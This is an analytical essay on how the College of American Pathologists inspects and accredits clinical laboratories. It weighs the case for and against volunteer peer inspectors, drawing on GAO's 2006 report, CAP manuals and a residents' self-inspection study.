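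According to the College of American Pathologists, a common reason for citing COM.01700 is that inspectors disagree with a laboratory's assessment or corrective action. Another is that laboratories misunderstand passing scores. The requirement is to investigate every unacceptable result, but a laboratory that gets four out of five samples right, and so usually passes with 80 percent, may assume it can ignore the fifth.

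### Phase I, Phase II and recommendations

Breaching a Phase I requirement may compromise quality but does not endanger anyone. Breaching a Phase II requirement may seriously affect the quality of the service, endanger patients, clients or staff, or violate regulations. For example, COM.01600, which requires staff to handle proficiency testing samples as part of the routine workload, is Phase II in the copy reproduced in *Questions from the CAP Common Checklist*.

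CAP assigns the phase when it writes the requirement, so the inspector only copies it onto the form. A government inspector, by contrast, decides whether a deficiency is condition-level. Under CAP's system, a laboratory that failed to investigate one bad result and one that never investigated any could both receive one Phase II deficiency for COM.01700. Only the inspector's written comments or further citations would show the difference. The number of Phase II deficiencies is therefore a crude measure of how dangerous a laboratory is.

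A recommendation has no such weight. Inspectors may give one when the laboratory complies but could do better, or when they have an idea that no requirement covers. CAP gives modest examples, such as keeping the staff's competency records in one place or printing the acceptable temperature range on the log sheet so staff can spot a bad reading.

### When an inspector must cite a deficiency

The College of American Pathologists requires inspectors to cite a deficiency when a laboratory does not meet the intent of a requirement. A laboratory can meet the intent in an unusual way, but having a written procedure that doesn't work is not enough. Other grounds for citation include a missing policy, a policy that staff do not follow, incomplete records, and unrecorded corrective action.

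CAP tells inspectors not to overlook a deficiency because it seems minor, but it also tells them to weigh the likely harm when records are incomplete. Strict and lenient inspectors can therefore both use CAP's instructions to justify their decisions, which is one reason judgement is hard to standardise.

The most common deficiencies are largely failures to do or record routine work. The College of American Pathologists mentions procedures that staff changed in practice but not on paper, missing maintenance records, and laboratories that did not compare their instruments twice a year. These faults do not prove that a patient received a wrong result, but some are more serious than they appear. If two analysers give different results and nobody has compared them, a patient whose blood goes through one on Monday and the other on Tuesday may seem to have got worse.

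Some requirements also take a lot of work. A laboratory must assess the competence of each person on each test system they use, by six methods that include watching them work and testing how they solve problems. Ten people who each use five systems may need as many as 300 assessments in each period. Even a well-run laboratory could miss a few, and an inspector who finds the gap still has to cite it.

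Staff sometimes fix a fault during the inspection. CAP calls this relatively rare and limits it to small things, such as signing one or two procedures or writing a policy to match what staff already do. The inspector cites the deficiency anyway and adds "corrected during inspection". Citing it makes sense because the fault persisted until an outsider noticed it, and the next team needs to check whether it has recurred. CAP may still ask for proof of the correction.

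Correcting a deficiency on the spot is not enough if it is recurring or may already have affected patients. For example, a laboratory that throws out an expired chemical must also check the results it reported while using that chemical.

If staff find a missing record before the team leaves, and it shows that the laboratory was complying all along, the finding was not a deficiency. The inspector crosses out the entry with a single line and initials and dates the change, so that anyone reading the form can see what happened.

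### The inspection report and its confidential part

The inspectors record their findings in the Inspector's Summation Report, with deficiencies on pink pages and recommendations on yellow ones. They include details such as the dates, tests and instruments involved. Under the 2023 manual, the handwritten copy that the team leader leaves with the laboratory is the official report. The leader must send the original to CAP within two business days, or within 24 hours if the team found significant problems. A leader who realises afterwards that the team forgot to cite something must tell CAP immediately in writing.

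The leader's confidential comments go in Part A of the report. CAP calls them "pivotal" to accreditation decisions, particularly when it denies accreditation, but the laboratory cannot respond to them. Part A also includes questions about how well the laboratory and its director meet CAP's standards. The one safeguard is that a leader who answers "no" to any of these questions must make sure the team has cited the corresponding requirements, including those on the director, so that the problem also appears in the report the laboratory receives.

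CAP also sends the comments to the next team leader, along with the list of past deficiencies, and warns that leader not to leave the list at the laboratory. An opinion the laboratory has never read can therefore affect how a different team approaches it two years later.

### Thirty days to respond or object

The laboratory must answer every deficiency online within 30 calendar days of the inspection or risk losing its accreditation. For a Phase I deficiency, it describes what it has done, and CAP asks for documents only in particular cases. For a Phase II deficiency, it must also send evidence that the correction is in use, such as completed log sheets, control results or records of retraining. CAP does not accept a blank form because it does not show that the laboratory is using the correction.

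A CAP technical specialist, who is a medical technologist, checks whether each response is complete and suits the problem. If not, the specialist asks for more, and the laboratory should reply within 10 days.

The laboratory can instead challenge a deficiency of either phase. Its first response must include the challenge and documents showing that it complied before the inspectors arrived. Records created or altered on or after the day of the inspection do not count. For example, if an inspector cited a laboratory because nobody could find the supervisor's review of the March control results, a signed and dated review that turned up in another folder could support a challenge, but a review done the following week would only correct the deficiency.

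If the reviewing commissioner accepts the challenge, the deficiency is removed from the final list and the permanent inspection record. Otherwise, the deficiency stays, and the laboratory may have to send further proof of correction. CAP does not accept challenges after it has made the accreditation decision.

### The commissioner and the committee

The regional commissioner can also make the findings harsher. The commissioner can change a recommendation to a deficiency if they think the laboratory was out of compliance, and the laboratory must then respond. They can also add a deficiency based on the confidential comments, if these show that the laboratory clearly failed a requirement at the time of the inspection. This gives some protection against inspectors who soften their findings to spare a colleague, but only if the inspectors wrote the problem down somewhere.

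CAP later gives the team leader feedback, which may include any patterns in the deficiencies the commissioner removed and the recommendations that became deficiencies. The leader is supposed to share it with the team. Inspectors can then learn whether they were too strict or too lenient, but the feedback may come too late to be much use to someone who inspects once every two years.

The Accreditation Committee makes the decision after receiving the commissioner's recommendation. It grants accreditation once the laboratory has responded acceptably to all its deficiencies and documented that it has corrected every Phase II deficiency. A laboratory can therefore do poorly at inspection and still be accredited without a second visit if its paperwork satisfies the reviewers. If they have doubts, the committee can require the laboratory to send further records at set intervals or to pass another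 inspection, which the laboratory normally pays for.

In 2023 CAP expected a decision about 75 days after the inspection. By 2025 it was telling laboratories to expect one within 50 days. If the process runs past the anniversary date, the laboratory keeps its existing status until the committee decides.

Separating the inspection from the decision spares the volunteers from having to tell a fellow pathologist that the laboratory has lost its accreditation. It also lets commissioners, who read many reports, treat similar laboratories alike. But the decision stays within the profession, since CAP members also serve as commissioners and sit on the committee.

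### The 2.5 percent threshold

Some files go through an expedited process called immediate review. One trigger is having deficiencies on more than 2.5 percent of the Phase II requirements that apply to the laboratory. If 1,000 apply, the limit is 25, and the 26th deficiency triggers the review. A small laboratory with 200 applicable requirements exceeds its limit at the sixth deficiency.

The threshold is a percentage, so large laboratories don't cross it merely because inspectors have more to check. But it counts deficiencies without weighing their severity, so 26 incomplete records would put a laboratory over the threshold, while three dangerous faults would not.

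The other trigger for immediate review, a citation for a problem with the laboratory's directorship, partly makes up for this because it applies whatever the total number of deficiencies. Team leaders are supposed to consider such a citation whenever they find a serious or systemic fault, so a few grave deficiencies can speed up the review if the leader traces them to the director. However, a leader who is reluctant to blame a fellow director can decide not to issue the citation.

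A laboratory with this many deficiencies may be unable to correct them all in 30 days. The commissioner can talk to the laboratory director and the state commissioner about whether correction is possible, or recommend that a team reinspect the problem areas. The commissioner can also recommend probation, suspension or denial right away.

### Probation, suspension and revocation

The Accreditation Committee has several sanctions, which the College of American Pathologists sets out as follows.

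| Sanction | Typical grounds | Effect on testing | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | No apparent substantial risk of harm, but the committee lacks facts or wants to monitor corrections | Continues as accredited testing | Until the committee lifts it |
| Probation with immediate jeopardy | Possible serious harm, for example from mixed-up specimens or an absent director | Continues during probation | Five business days to correct the faults |
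| Probation with suspension | Substantial risk of harm that needs more study or seems correctable, or failure to enrol in or pass proficiency testing | The suspended section may not offer accredited testing | Usually 45 days |
| Denial or revocation | The laboratory fails a standard and cannot correct the fault in time | Affected sections must stop if they rely on CAP accreditation to meet regulations | The laboratory may reapply after six months |

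Of the middle two sanctions, probation with immediate jeopardy gives a laboratory only days to act, but under the manual's general rule the laboratory can keep testing patients' specimens in the meantime. Suspension allows more time but stops accredited testing in the affected section. It also puts the rest of the laboratory's accreditation at risk, because the committee must end a suspension by either reinstating the section or revoking the whole laboratory's accreditation.

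CAP notifies CMS, the Joint Commission and other bodies that rely on its accreditation when it imposes probation or moves to deny or revoke accreditation. The laboratory has 30 days to appeal a denial or revocation, and the decision stands during the appeal. CAP's manual gives no figures for how often the committee uses these sanctions.

A laboratory that repeatedly fails proficiency testing may have to stop performing a test, even without an inspection. For tests that CLIA regulates, CAP must order the laboratory to stop that testing for six months if, within the last 12 rounds, it has three unsatisfactory scores in a row or two separate sets of two out of three. Before it resumes, the laboratory must explain what it has corrected, show how it made sure that patients' results were accurate, and pass a fresh set of samples. The pass mark is 80 percent for most tests but 100 percent for blood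 grouping and compatibility, where one mistake can kill a transfusion patient.

### Between inspections

Under the 2023 manual, laboratories had 60 days from receiving the materials to complete the self-inspection between visits, and about 30 days afterwards to correct any deficiencies. Skipping the self-inspection is a serious deficiency that can lead to an immediate inspection or loss of accreditation, though CAP may not find out until the next inspection team asks for the records.

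CAP can reopen a laboratory's case at any time. Laboratories must report a change of director, owner or location, and any of these may lead to an extra inspection. A complaint may also lead to one. CAP does not give the laboratory the complainant's name unless the complainant agrees. A Complaints and Investigations Committee decides whether the evidence supports the complaint and what the laboratory must do, and it can refer the case to the Accreditation Committee. If CAP has the complainant's contact details, it sends them a letter confirming that the investigation is complete.

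### Who sees the findings

CAP treats all inspection findings as confidential. Inspectors may not discuss them with anyone outside CAP and the inspected laboratory, and they must have the used checklists and other papers shredded after the visit. CAP also promises to cover volunteers' legal costs if somebody sues them over work done in good faith, which should make them less afraid to record a serious fault.

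Regulators see much more than the public does. The laboratory director signs terms that authorise CAP to share inspection reports and proficiency testing data with bodies such as CMS and the Joint Commission. State agencies can ask for the accreditation decision. A newly accredited laboratory receives a certificate, a press release and instructions for displaying CAP's mark, but patients cannot learn from these how many deficiencies the inspectors found.

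Under the terms, anyone may ask a laboratory that is subject to CLIA for its annual proficiency testing results, and the laboratory must make them available on a reasonable basis. The terms give outsiders no similar right to see the list of deficiencies. Apart from CAP and the authorities, the outsiders who know most about a laboratory's faults are its volunteer inspectors, who may work for competing laboratories.

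## The case for inspection by working colleagues

CAP publicly defended its volunteers in 2006, when GAO questioned whether people who inspect about one laboratory a year could match full-time staff. In a letter that GAO printed with its report, CAP's president, Thomas Sodeman, wrote that GAO had undervalued working professionals and offered "no factual evidence" that they were less effective. The following month he told a U.S. House subcommittee that current laboratory experience, combined with training, made CAP's inspectors "uniquely qualified".

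The lack of proof that volunteer inspectors are worse does not show that they are better. Most of the evidence in their favor comes from people with a stake in the program, including CAP's officers and the unnamed satisfied customers it quotes on its website. But several of these supporters' arguments are plausible, and some can be checked against independent evidence.

### Knowing the work

CAP's web page for laboratories, *Peer Inspections*, argues that CAP inspectors understand a laboratory's difficulties because they face the same ones every day. Carol Rauch, a pathologist on CAP's Checklists Committee, told the microbiologist Andrea Prinzi (2022) that patients are safer when the inspector has "similar experience and qualifications" to the people being inspected.

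Antibiotic testing, which Rauch discussed in the same interview, is one area where that experience might help. A microbiology laboratory exposes a patient's bacteria to different concentrations of a drug and finds the lowest one that stops them growing. It then compares that concentration with a published cutoff, called a breakpoint, to decide whether to report that the drug should work. Standards bodies revise breakpoints from time to time, usually downwards. A laboratory using an outdated breakpoint can have a clear written procedure, well-trained staff and perfect control results, and still tell a physician that a drug will work when the current breakpoint does not support that conclusion.

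A microbiologist who has recently changed breakpoints at another laboratory would know where the change tends to go wrong. The laboratory's test panel may not include low enough concentrations, or the manufacturer may not have updated its software. The new result also passes through several computer systems before it reaches the patient's report, so the inspector should look at the report as well as the test.

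However, CAP has since added a checklist requirement that laboratories know which breakpoints they use and replace obsolete ones within three years, so an inspector who has never made the change can now ask about it. Current experience is therefore most useful for catching mistakes that the checklist doesn't yet cover, and nobody knows how many of those mistakes volunteer inspectors find.

Inspectors for other organisations also know laboratories well. The Joint Commission's president told the House subcommittee that its inspectors were experienced medical technologists and pathologists who had passed a certification examination. Inspectors also don't need a current laboratory job to notice some problems. Officials in two states told GAO that their inspectors had found quality control records filled in with the same handwriting and the same coloured pen, which suggested that someone had written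 them all at once.

In its letter, CAP also cited proficiency testing results. If colleagues catch more bad procedures, the laboratories they inspect should get more accurate results. GAO's figures show that a smaller share of CAP's laboratories than of the Joint Commission's had failures, but the gap narrowed from 2.5 percentage points in 1999 to one in 2003. Sodeman wrote in the letter that CAP's laboratories did better "for the most part", but at the hearing he said only that the data showed CAP's system to be "comparable to other models".

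The claim made at the hearing is easier to defend. Sodeman also stressed that laboratories volunteer for CAP's stricter requirements, so any lead CAP laboratories have may also exist because careful laboratories are more likely to choose CAP. A fairer test would have volunteers and full-time staff inspect the same laboratories separately. CMS's validation surveys come closest to that.

### Specialties that change quickly

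An inspector who leaves laboratory work loses touch with its methods. Defenders of peer inspection argue that this matters most in fields such as genetics, where a permanent inspectorate would struggle to keep up. CAP can instead recruit someone who currently performs the tests, and it says that no other accreditor uses specialty inspectors. Its website quotes the director of a molecular diagnostics laboratory as saying that the last team knew the field "forwards and backwards". CAP chose the quotation and does not name the director, so it is evidence of little more than one customer's satisfaction with one team.

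Paul Bachner, a former CAP president who sat on its Accreditation Committee, was less confident in *LAP at 50* (Ford, 2012), an article in CAP's own magazine. He expected inspections to become harder because some technology would be "beyond the technical expertise of our current inspectors", including himself. He thought a visit might not be the best way to judge a laboratory in complex areas such as molecular testing, and that CAP might review more of the documents beforehand at its headquarters.

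Bachner's doubts point to a limit on recruiting inspectors from working laboratories. CAP can't find a colleague who knows a method until enough laboratories have adopted it. When a test is new, few people outside the laboratory that developed it may understand it well.

The need for current expertise is a good reason to put practitioners on an inspection team, but it doesn't require leaving out professional inspectors or relying on volunteers for the whole team. *How hospital survey teams function* describes the approach introduced in 2013 by the Care Quality Commission, England's hospital regulator. Its employed inspectors worked alongside National Health Service clinicians and managers chosen for their expertise, and members of the public who had used hospital services. A senior clinician or manager chaired each team, working closely with one of the regulator's own inspectors.

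### Each visit can teach two laboratories

A CAP president wrote in CAP Today, the society's magazine, that in a CAP inspection "the learning cuts both ways". The inspected laboratory gets advice, and the inspectors see how another laboratory has solved a problem they have in their own. Another president, Gene Herbek, conceded that laboratories are short of time but thought the exchange let them see themselves as others might.

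Some inspectors say they plan to use what they have seen. In *Gold standard* (2009), a post on a hospital blog, the hospital's chief of pathology, Jeffrey Saffitz, reported that almost all the members of a visiting team had learned a great deal and intended to adopt many of his laboratory's policies. Saffitz was celebrating an excellent inspection, though, and the inspectors may have been speaking out of politeness. To find out whether they adopted the policies, someone would have to visit their own laboratories months later.

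COLA, which employs its inspectors, said in its own letter to GAO that each of them sees hundreds of laboratories a year and can share that experience during visits. GAO's figures were lower, at 30 to about 200 inspections a year for full-time staff, but that is still far more than a volunteer does. A staff inspector can therefore compare many more laboratories and spread a good idea faster. A volunteer, however, has a laboratory to take the idea back to and, if they are a director or supervisor, the authority to introduce it there.

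There is more evidence that inspecting teaches trainees. Bachner told Ford that he always takes a couple of senior residents on inspections, and that they call it one of the most memorable parts of their training. David Booker, who inspected as a resident, went on to chair CAP's Council on Accreditation. These recollections come from people who liked the program enough to help run it, but one group of pathologists has tried to measure the learning.

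### The University of Florida study

*Pathology Residents Comprise Inspection Team for a CAP Self-Inspection* (Beal, Kresak and Yachnis, 2017) describes a self-inspection carried out by 16 residents and 7 fellows (physicians in further specialist training) at their own hospital. The hospital system had about 1,000 beds, and its core laboratories performed around 10 million tests a year.

The trainees attended four one-hour lunchtime seminars, starting 11 weeks before the inspection, and completed CAP's inspector training. They received their checklists seven weeks ahead, and many worked in groups that paired beginners with more advanced trainees. The laboratory knew the date, which was the main difference from a peer inspection, but the trainees followed the same routine, including the interviews, the private team meeting and the summation conference.

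They took a 20-question multiple-choice test at the first seminar and again after the inspection. The average score rose from 64.6 to 80 percent, or from about 13 correct answers to 16. Beal and colleagues call this 15 percent higher, but it is 15 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant, but there was no comparison group, so it could have come from the seminars, the CAP training, the inspection or having seen the questions before.

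Most of the questions tested knowledge of the rules, such as how often CAP inspects a laboratory. The recorded scores fell on three of them. One asked what CLIA stands for, and the published answer key gives the last word as "Act" instead of "Amendments", so scores on it may have fallen because more trainees had learned the right name.

The other two questions concerned problems that inspectors face in practice. Before the inspection, 13 of the 23 trainees knew that a supervisor who disputes a finding can call CAP during the visit, but only 9 gave that answer afterwards. The number who knew how to find an inspector for an unfamiliar specialty fell from 16 to 13. Changes this small may be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the trainees got better at handling difficult situations.

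The study measures what inspectors learn but not which deficiencies they find. One trainee wrote that the team had uncovered "a significant number of deficiencies", but the article gives no count, and no second team checked for deficiencies the trainees had missed. Beal and colleagues suggested comparing the trainees' findings with those of later peer inspections. The trainees also inspected their own institution, so the study can't show whether ideas pass from one laboratory to another.

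Other teachers of pathology think inspections work well as training. Beal and colleagues cite a 2011 survey of 54 program directors, about half of whom used real or mock inspections for teaching. Ninety-six percent rated the method moderately or highly effective. These directors were outside CAP's management, but they were rating their own teaching.

### Whether staff speak openly

Defenders also expect laboratory staff to talk more freely to someone who does the same job. A technologist might admit to a fellow technologist that everyone skips a tedious step, but hide it from a government official.

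There is little independent evidence for inspection by working colleagues. In *CLIA Onsite Survey Experiences* (2024), the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked its 110 member laboratories about their most recent inspection, and 56 replied. One respondent found CAP more collaborative than CMS and recommended it. But CAP carried out only two of the 55 inspections described, compared with 44 by CMS.

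The survey is more informative about inspectors who are not peers. Respondents agreed in 98% of their ratings that CMS's regional inspectors had behaved professionally. Ten respondents praised their inspectors in written comments, and some described the visit as a partnership or valued the inspectors' advice. Laboratories can evidently have a good working relationship with a government inspector. However, the survey went to directors and quality managers, so it can't show what bench staff chose not to say.

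In October 2004 CAP began requiring laboratories to display posters explaining how to complain about poor quality. According to GAO, complaints averaged 11 a month in the nine months before the change and 22 a month in the three months after it. The increase suggests that some staff had concerns they reported only once they knew how, even though peer inspectors had been visiting these laboratories for years.

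A visiting colleague can even make it harder for a worker to speak up, because an inspector from a nearby laboratory may know the worker's supervisor. Managers can have reasons to be guarded too. Rauch told Prinzi that some laboratories tie a manager's pay to the inspection's outcome.

### Whether directors accept the criticism

Directors may also take criticism better from an equal than from an official. In interviews for *The link between quality and accreditation of residency programs*, accreditors of medical training programs agreed that the reviewer should be a peer, and one liked having a colleague who could "understand my reality". The interviewees were reviewers themselves, so they had some reason to value the role.

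Bachner gave Ford an example of how a colleague can be tactful without dropping a finding. A member of his team saw the medical director of a microbiology laboratory drinking coffee in the laboratory, and asked whether to cite it. Bachner told her to record the deficiency, tell the summation conference only that "one of the people" had been drinking coffee, and talk to the director in private. This spared the director embarrassment, but the administrator at the conference would not have learned that the person in charge had broken the rule.

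Criticism from peers can lead to improvement. C. Robert Baisden, a CAP commissioner, told Ford about an inspector who found 22 deficiencies in a blood bank in Calcutta. When CAP reinspected it six months later, it found none, and the staff thanked the team for teaching them "how to run a laboratory". The laboratory also wanted CAP's accreditation, so it had a strong reason to fix the faults whoever had found them.

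Professional ties can also affect what an inspection records. In Florida, a laboratory director was so upset by one deficiency that the organisers struck it out as "corrected on site" to avoid a dispute between the trainee who had found it and a mentor. The trainee was junior to the director, so the case supports CAP's preference for team leaders of similar rank. Still, the organisers changed a finding to protect a professional relationship, and directors have such relationships with one another too.

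Most laboratories don't argue with government inspectors either. In APHL's survey, 41 of the 44 laboratories that CMS had inspected did not challenge the findings at the closing meeting. Some may have disagreed but kept quiet because CMS has power over them.

### Donated labour

In a 2021 press release, CAP's president, Patrick Godbey, credited the program's quality to the "thousands of dedicated laboratory professionals" who volunteer. Because so many people volunteer, CAP can send a large team for a short time. A microbiologist can inspect microbiology while a chemist inspects chemistry, so the laboratory gets back to normal sooner.

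In the Florida inspection, 23 trainees worked through 76 checklists in one day. Two full-time inspectors would have needed more than two working weeks to put in the same hours. The trainees were beginners, and one complained that they had been "spread out too thin", so experienced staff would probably have needed less time. In APHL's survey, CMS sent an average of about two inspectors, who stayed for two and a half days.

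CAP would find it hard to give up its volunteers, because replacing them would take a much larger staff than it has ever reported. If each of its 4,000 or more inspections a year took six inspector days, the low end of the figure for hospital networks, the total would be at least 24,000 days. If a full-time inspector could spend 150 days a year in laboratories, CAP would need about 160 of them, before allowing for preparation. It employed 11 in November 2005. The estimate is rough, since many laboratories are small and practised inspectors may work faster.

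CAP gets the volunteers' labour for free, but their own laboratories have to do without them while they inspect. The Joint Commission's president told the House subcommittee in 2006 that technologists were already in short supply.

CAP's leaders have favoured smaller teams abroad, where the cost is more visible because laboratories pay for their inspectors' travel. Baisden told Ford that one way to keep the program affordable was to send very experienced people who could each handle three checklists. CAP had also begun to train local inspectors in China so that it would not have to fly whole teams from the United States.

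## The case against: teaching instead of citing, and too little practice

Sodeman's letter was a reply to *Clinical Lab Quality*, GAO's June 2006 report. Members of Congress had asked for the report after publicity about unreliable laboratory results in several states, including at a Maryland hospital whose laboratory CAP had accredited. GAO mainly criticised CMS. *Clinical Labs* (2006), the accompanying testimony to a House subcommittee, lists six weaknesses in the oversight of laboratories, and CAP's volunteer teams are only one of them. Still, *Clinical Lab Quality* contains much of the case against inspection by working colleagues. GAO argues that they sometimes teach when they should cite, and have too little training and practice. It also criticises the long notice that laboratories got of their visits.

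### How GAO investigated

GAO did the work from January 2005 to May 2006. It reviewed the law and the inspecting organisations' procedures, analysed CMS's data, and interviewed officials from CMS, ten state agencies, the exempt programs in New York and Washington, and the three largest accreditors. The ten states included some that reported few serious deficiencies and some that reported many. GAO also interviewed nine CAP volunteers to learn how the inspections worked in practice.

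These nine people are a poor sample of CAP's volunteers. GAO chose them from the 36 who had inspected the Maryland laboratory between 1999 and 2003, and the later scandal there may have made them more critical of the program than most volunteers were. Their remarks show what can happen on a CAP inspection, but not how often it does. The figures on training and notice came from CAP itself, which had little reason to exaggerate them because they reflect badly on it.

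GAO also had no good way to compare what different inspectors found. State agencies classed 8 percent of their requirements as serious, CAP 80 percent, and the Joint Commission all of them. CAP and COLA spent about four months matching their findings to the federal conditions. More than half of their laboratories then appeared to have a deficiency in at least one condition, but both organisations acknowledged that this overstated the number with serious problems. GAO's case against the volunteers therefore rests on how they prepared and what they told interviewers, and very little on faults they had missed.

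### When a fault becomes advice

One of the nine volunteers, who had more than 30 years of laboratory experience, estimated that most pathologists see inspections as educational rather than as assessments of compliance. Pathologists usually lead the teams, and another volunteer said that some leaders emphasised education more than others. One person's estimate is weak evidence about a whole profession, but it fits how the College of American Pathologists still describes its inspections, as an "educational, peer-based approach".

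Teaching becomes a problem when it replaces the citation. Suppose an inspector discovers that nobody reviewed the control results for March. If the inspector cites a deficiency, the laboratory must respond, and the next team will see it on the list of past faults. A recommendation requires no response and does not go on that list, and in 2006, according to GAO, recommendations did not appear in the inspection report either. If the inspector gives the advice only in conversation, the commissioner has nothing to review. Two years later, another team may find the same gap, think it is new and give the same advice.

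Missing citations also mislead anyone who uses inspection findings to judge whether laboratories are improving. CMS told GAO that the share of laboratories with deficiencies had fallen from about 80 percent in 1994 to about 42 percent in 2004. GAO objected that these figures mixed serious deficiencies with minor ones, included the years when physicians' offices first came under regulation, and left out accredited laboratories. The share would also have fallen if inspectors had begun explaining more deficiencies to laboratories instead of citing them.

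### Government inspectors did it too

State inspectors have no laboratory of their own to protect, yet GAO found the same habit among them. In 2004, six states reported no condition-level deficiencies, while South Carolina reported them at about a quarter of the laboratories it inspected. Some of the six inspected only a few dozen laboratories, but Connecticut inspected 140. At the national average rate of 6.3 percent, the chance of finding none there would have been about one in 9,000, so either Connecticut's laboratories were unusually good or its inspectors were unusually reluctant to cite them.

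The interviews suggested that reluctance explained at least some of the differences between states. Officials in one state said that inspectors would teach the rules to laboratory workers, particularly new ones, instead of citing a condition-level deficiency. In another, inspectors preferred to cite several standard-level deficiencies so the state could use its own penalties and avoid the federal process. GAO also heard about a patient who died after a laboratory worker mixed up samples for a transfusion. The laboratory had made extensive corrections by the time the inspector arrived, so the state cited only a standard-level deficiency, for documentation errors. CMS officials agreed that there was essentially no condition-level deficiency left to cite.

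For some rules, CMS's official policy was to teach laboratories instead of citing them. When stricter quality control rules came into use in January 2004, CMS told state inspectors to list breaches in a cover letter and leave them out of the inspection report. It planned to do this for two years but extended the period by about two more, partly because laboratories had not accepted some of the new procedures. Similarly, when CMS introduced proficiency testing for people who read Pap smears, it would not cite a laboratory in 2005 or 2006 because its staff failed, provided that they took the test and followed the rules on retesting.

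Sympathy between colleagues therefore can't be the only reason inspectors teach instead of citing. Any inspector who sees the job as helping laboratories improve may prefer advice to a citation. Peer inspectors might be more tempted to do this because they can expect their own laboratories to be inspected, but GAO did not measure whether they were.

The accreditors denied that they had to choose between teaching and enforcing. CAP wrote to GAO that the two aims "are not mutually exclusive" and that laboratories learn from having their deficiencies identified and corrected. COLA wrote that its inspectors cited every problem they found and showed the laboratory how to fix it. The Joint Commission argued that punishing laboratories for repeated deficiencies would encourage them to cover up problems. That is a reasonable argument for using sanctions sparingly, but it does not justify leaving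 a deficiency off the record, since an inspector can cite it and then explain how to correct it. GAO similarly concluded that education should complement enforcement but not replace it.

GAO addressed all 13 of its recommendations to CMS, including one to make regulation the primary goal of inspections. According to GAO, CMS gave 261 inspectors and managers a week of training in September 2006 on citing deficiencies consistently. It also revised its guidance to stress enforcement and set up a group to clarify which findings inspectors must always cite. Because of these steps, GAO marked the recommendation as implemented before anyone knew whether inspectors had begun to cite more.

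CAP now trains volunteers to cite unmet requirements, for example in its *Inspection Team Member Training*, a course offered from February 2024 to May 2025. CAP also tells inspectors in its 2023 manual to avoid a "negative, unduly critical, or punitive attitude". A tactful inspector can follow both instructions, but one who dislikes confrontation could take the second as a reason not to cite an unmet requirement, and CAP would probably never find out.

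### Seven weeks to prepare

In 2004, CAP gave laboratories an average of seven weeks' notice of their inspection date. State agencies could give up to two weeks, the Joint Commission gave four, COLA gave twelve, and New York gave none. GAO took CAP's figure from actual inspections and the others from stated policy, so the comparison is approximate.

A CAP volunteer told GAO about a pathologist who had cleaned up and signed about three months of quality control records the night before an inspection. Laboratories review these records regularly to notice when an analyser starts to drift. If one had drifted in the first week, patients could have received wrong results for three months before anyone looked. The records might still have seemed complete to the inspectors the next morning. Officials at CMS's regional offices and most of the state agencies acknowledged that announced inspections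 may not always give a realistic picture of a laboratory.

COLA, which gave the longest notice, disagreed. It told GAO that it knew of no research showing that preparation hides problems, and that a laboratory could fabricate little of the evidence in a short time. Staff qualifications and failed proficiency tests, for example, are hard to invent or erase. COLA added that a laboratory that used the notice to correct its procedures would improve sooner, and that potential whistleblowers might be away on the day of a surprise visit. These are fair points, but someone could produce the pathologist's signatures overnight. GAO replied that laboratories should be correcting their procedures all the time, not because an inspection is coming.

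CAP and the Joint Commission had already begun unannounced inspections when the report appeared. The Joint Commission stopped announcing its inspections of most hospital laboratories in January 2006. CAP began phasing in unannounced inspections that spring, after a program review it had started in 2004 because of the Maryland case. A CAP team could arrive up to six months before the anniversary of the laboratory's last inspection. Later in 2006, CMS limited notice to two weeks for all the inspecting organisations, and COLA promised to comply by early 2008. CMS also told GAO that it would promote unannounced inspections at larger laboratories.

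Both accreditors have since returned to announcing inspections. CAP did so in stages between 2023 and 2025 and now gives up to two weeks' notice. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission to alert labs ahead of surveys* reports that the Joint Commission would give laboratories up to 14 days' notice from 2 June 2025. The Joint Commission cited feedback from accredited organisations and wanted to reduce their administrative burden.

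The two-week limit is much shorter than seven weeks and also applies to state inspectors, so this criticism no longer applies to CAP in particular. However, the pathologist in GAO's report needed only one night.

### From no training to half a day

Until mid-2006, CAP did not require its volunteer inspectors to train, though it encouraged them to take a course at least once every three years. By CAP's own figures, two-thirds of those who had recently taken part in an inspection had received no formal training in the three to five years before it. Two of the nine volunteers GAO interviewed had not trained because it was optional, and two others said nobody had told them the training existed. CMS required state inspectors to train, yet it had approved CAP's program without a similar rule.

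The table compares the training different inspectors needed. The figures for 2006 come from GAO, and those for CAP's current course format come from a May 2022 article by Newitt.

| Inspectors | Training | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CAP volunteers | Optional | Until mid-2006 |
| CAP volunteers | One to two days | Planned from mid-2006 |
| CAP volunteers | Up to 4.5 hours for members and 5 for leaders | Course introduced in December 2021 |
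| CAP staff inspectors | Six months before inspecting independently | 2006 |
| State inspectors | Five days, then periodic advanced courses | 2006 |
| COLA inspectors | Five weeks, then 20 hours a year | 2006 |

CAP gave its own employees six months of preparation, far more than it asked of volunteers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a staff inspector may have to judge a whole laboratory, while a volunteer usually covers one or two sections as part of a team. Volunteers also arrive with current knowledge of the tests. But inspecting takes skills that running tests does not necessarily teach, such as choosing which records to pull, getting a nervous technologist to talk and deciding when a gap is serious enough to cite.

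CAP told GAO that it would require training for team leaders from July 2006 and for team members in 2007. They could attend a seminar or study online. Afterwards they would have to take more training or pass an evaluation, so that everyone had shown competence within two years of an inspection. Three of the nine volunteers thought mandatory training was important, but some wondered when people with demanding jobs would find the time. GAO said the plan partly met its concern, but the training was much less extensive than other organisations required.

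CAP has since made the training shorter and less frequent. The course introduced in December 2021 begins each topic with questions and lets anyone who answers them all correctly skip the topic, so an experienced inspector may need much less than five hours. It has no final examination. Ericka Olgaard, who chaired CAP's Accreditation Education Committee, told Newitt that the course "doesn't let you fail", because people move on only once they have mastered a topic or tested out of it. She also said that CAP no longer required inspectors to train every two years, though she thought everyone should refresh their knowledge before the next inspection.

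Skipping familiar material is sensible, and the software shows returning users what has changed since they last took the course. But CAP only encourages volunteers to return, so someone who trained in 2022 could inspect several years later without looking at the course again. CAP has answered the complaint that many volunteers had no training, but its course takes about half a working day, compared with the five days state inspectors needed in 2006. The figures for the other organisations are twenty years old, and their training may have changed too.

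### One laboratory a year

CAP could lengthen its course fairly easily. Giving volunteers more practice would be much harder, because the program divides the inspections among many people who have other jobs. GAO reported that a volunteer does about one inspection a year and a full-time inspector does 30 to about 200. At the low end of that range, a full-time inspector does about as many inspections in four months as a volunteer does in ten years.

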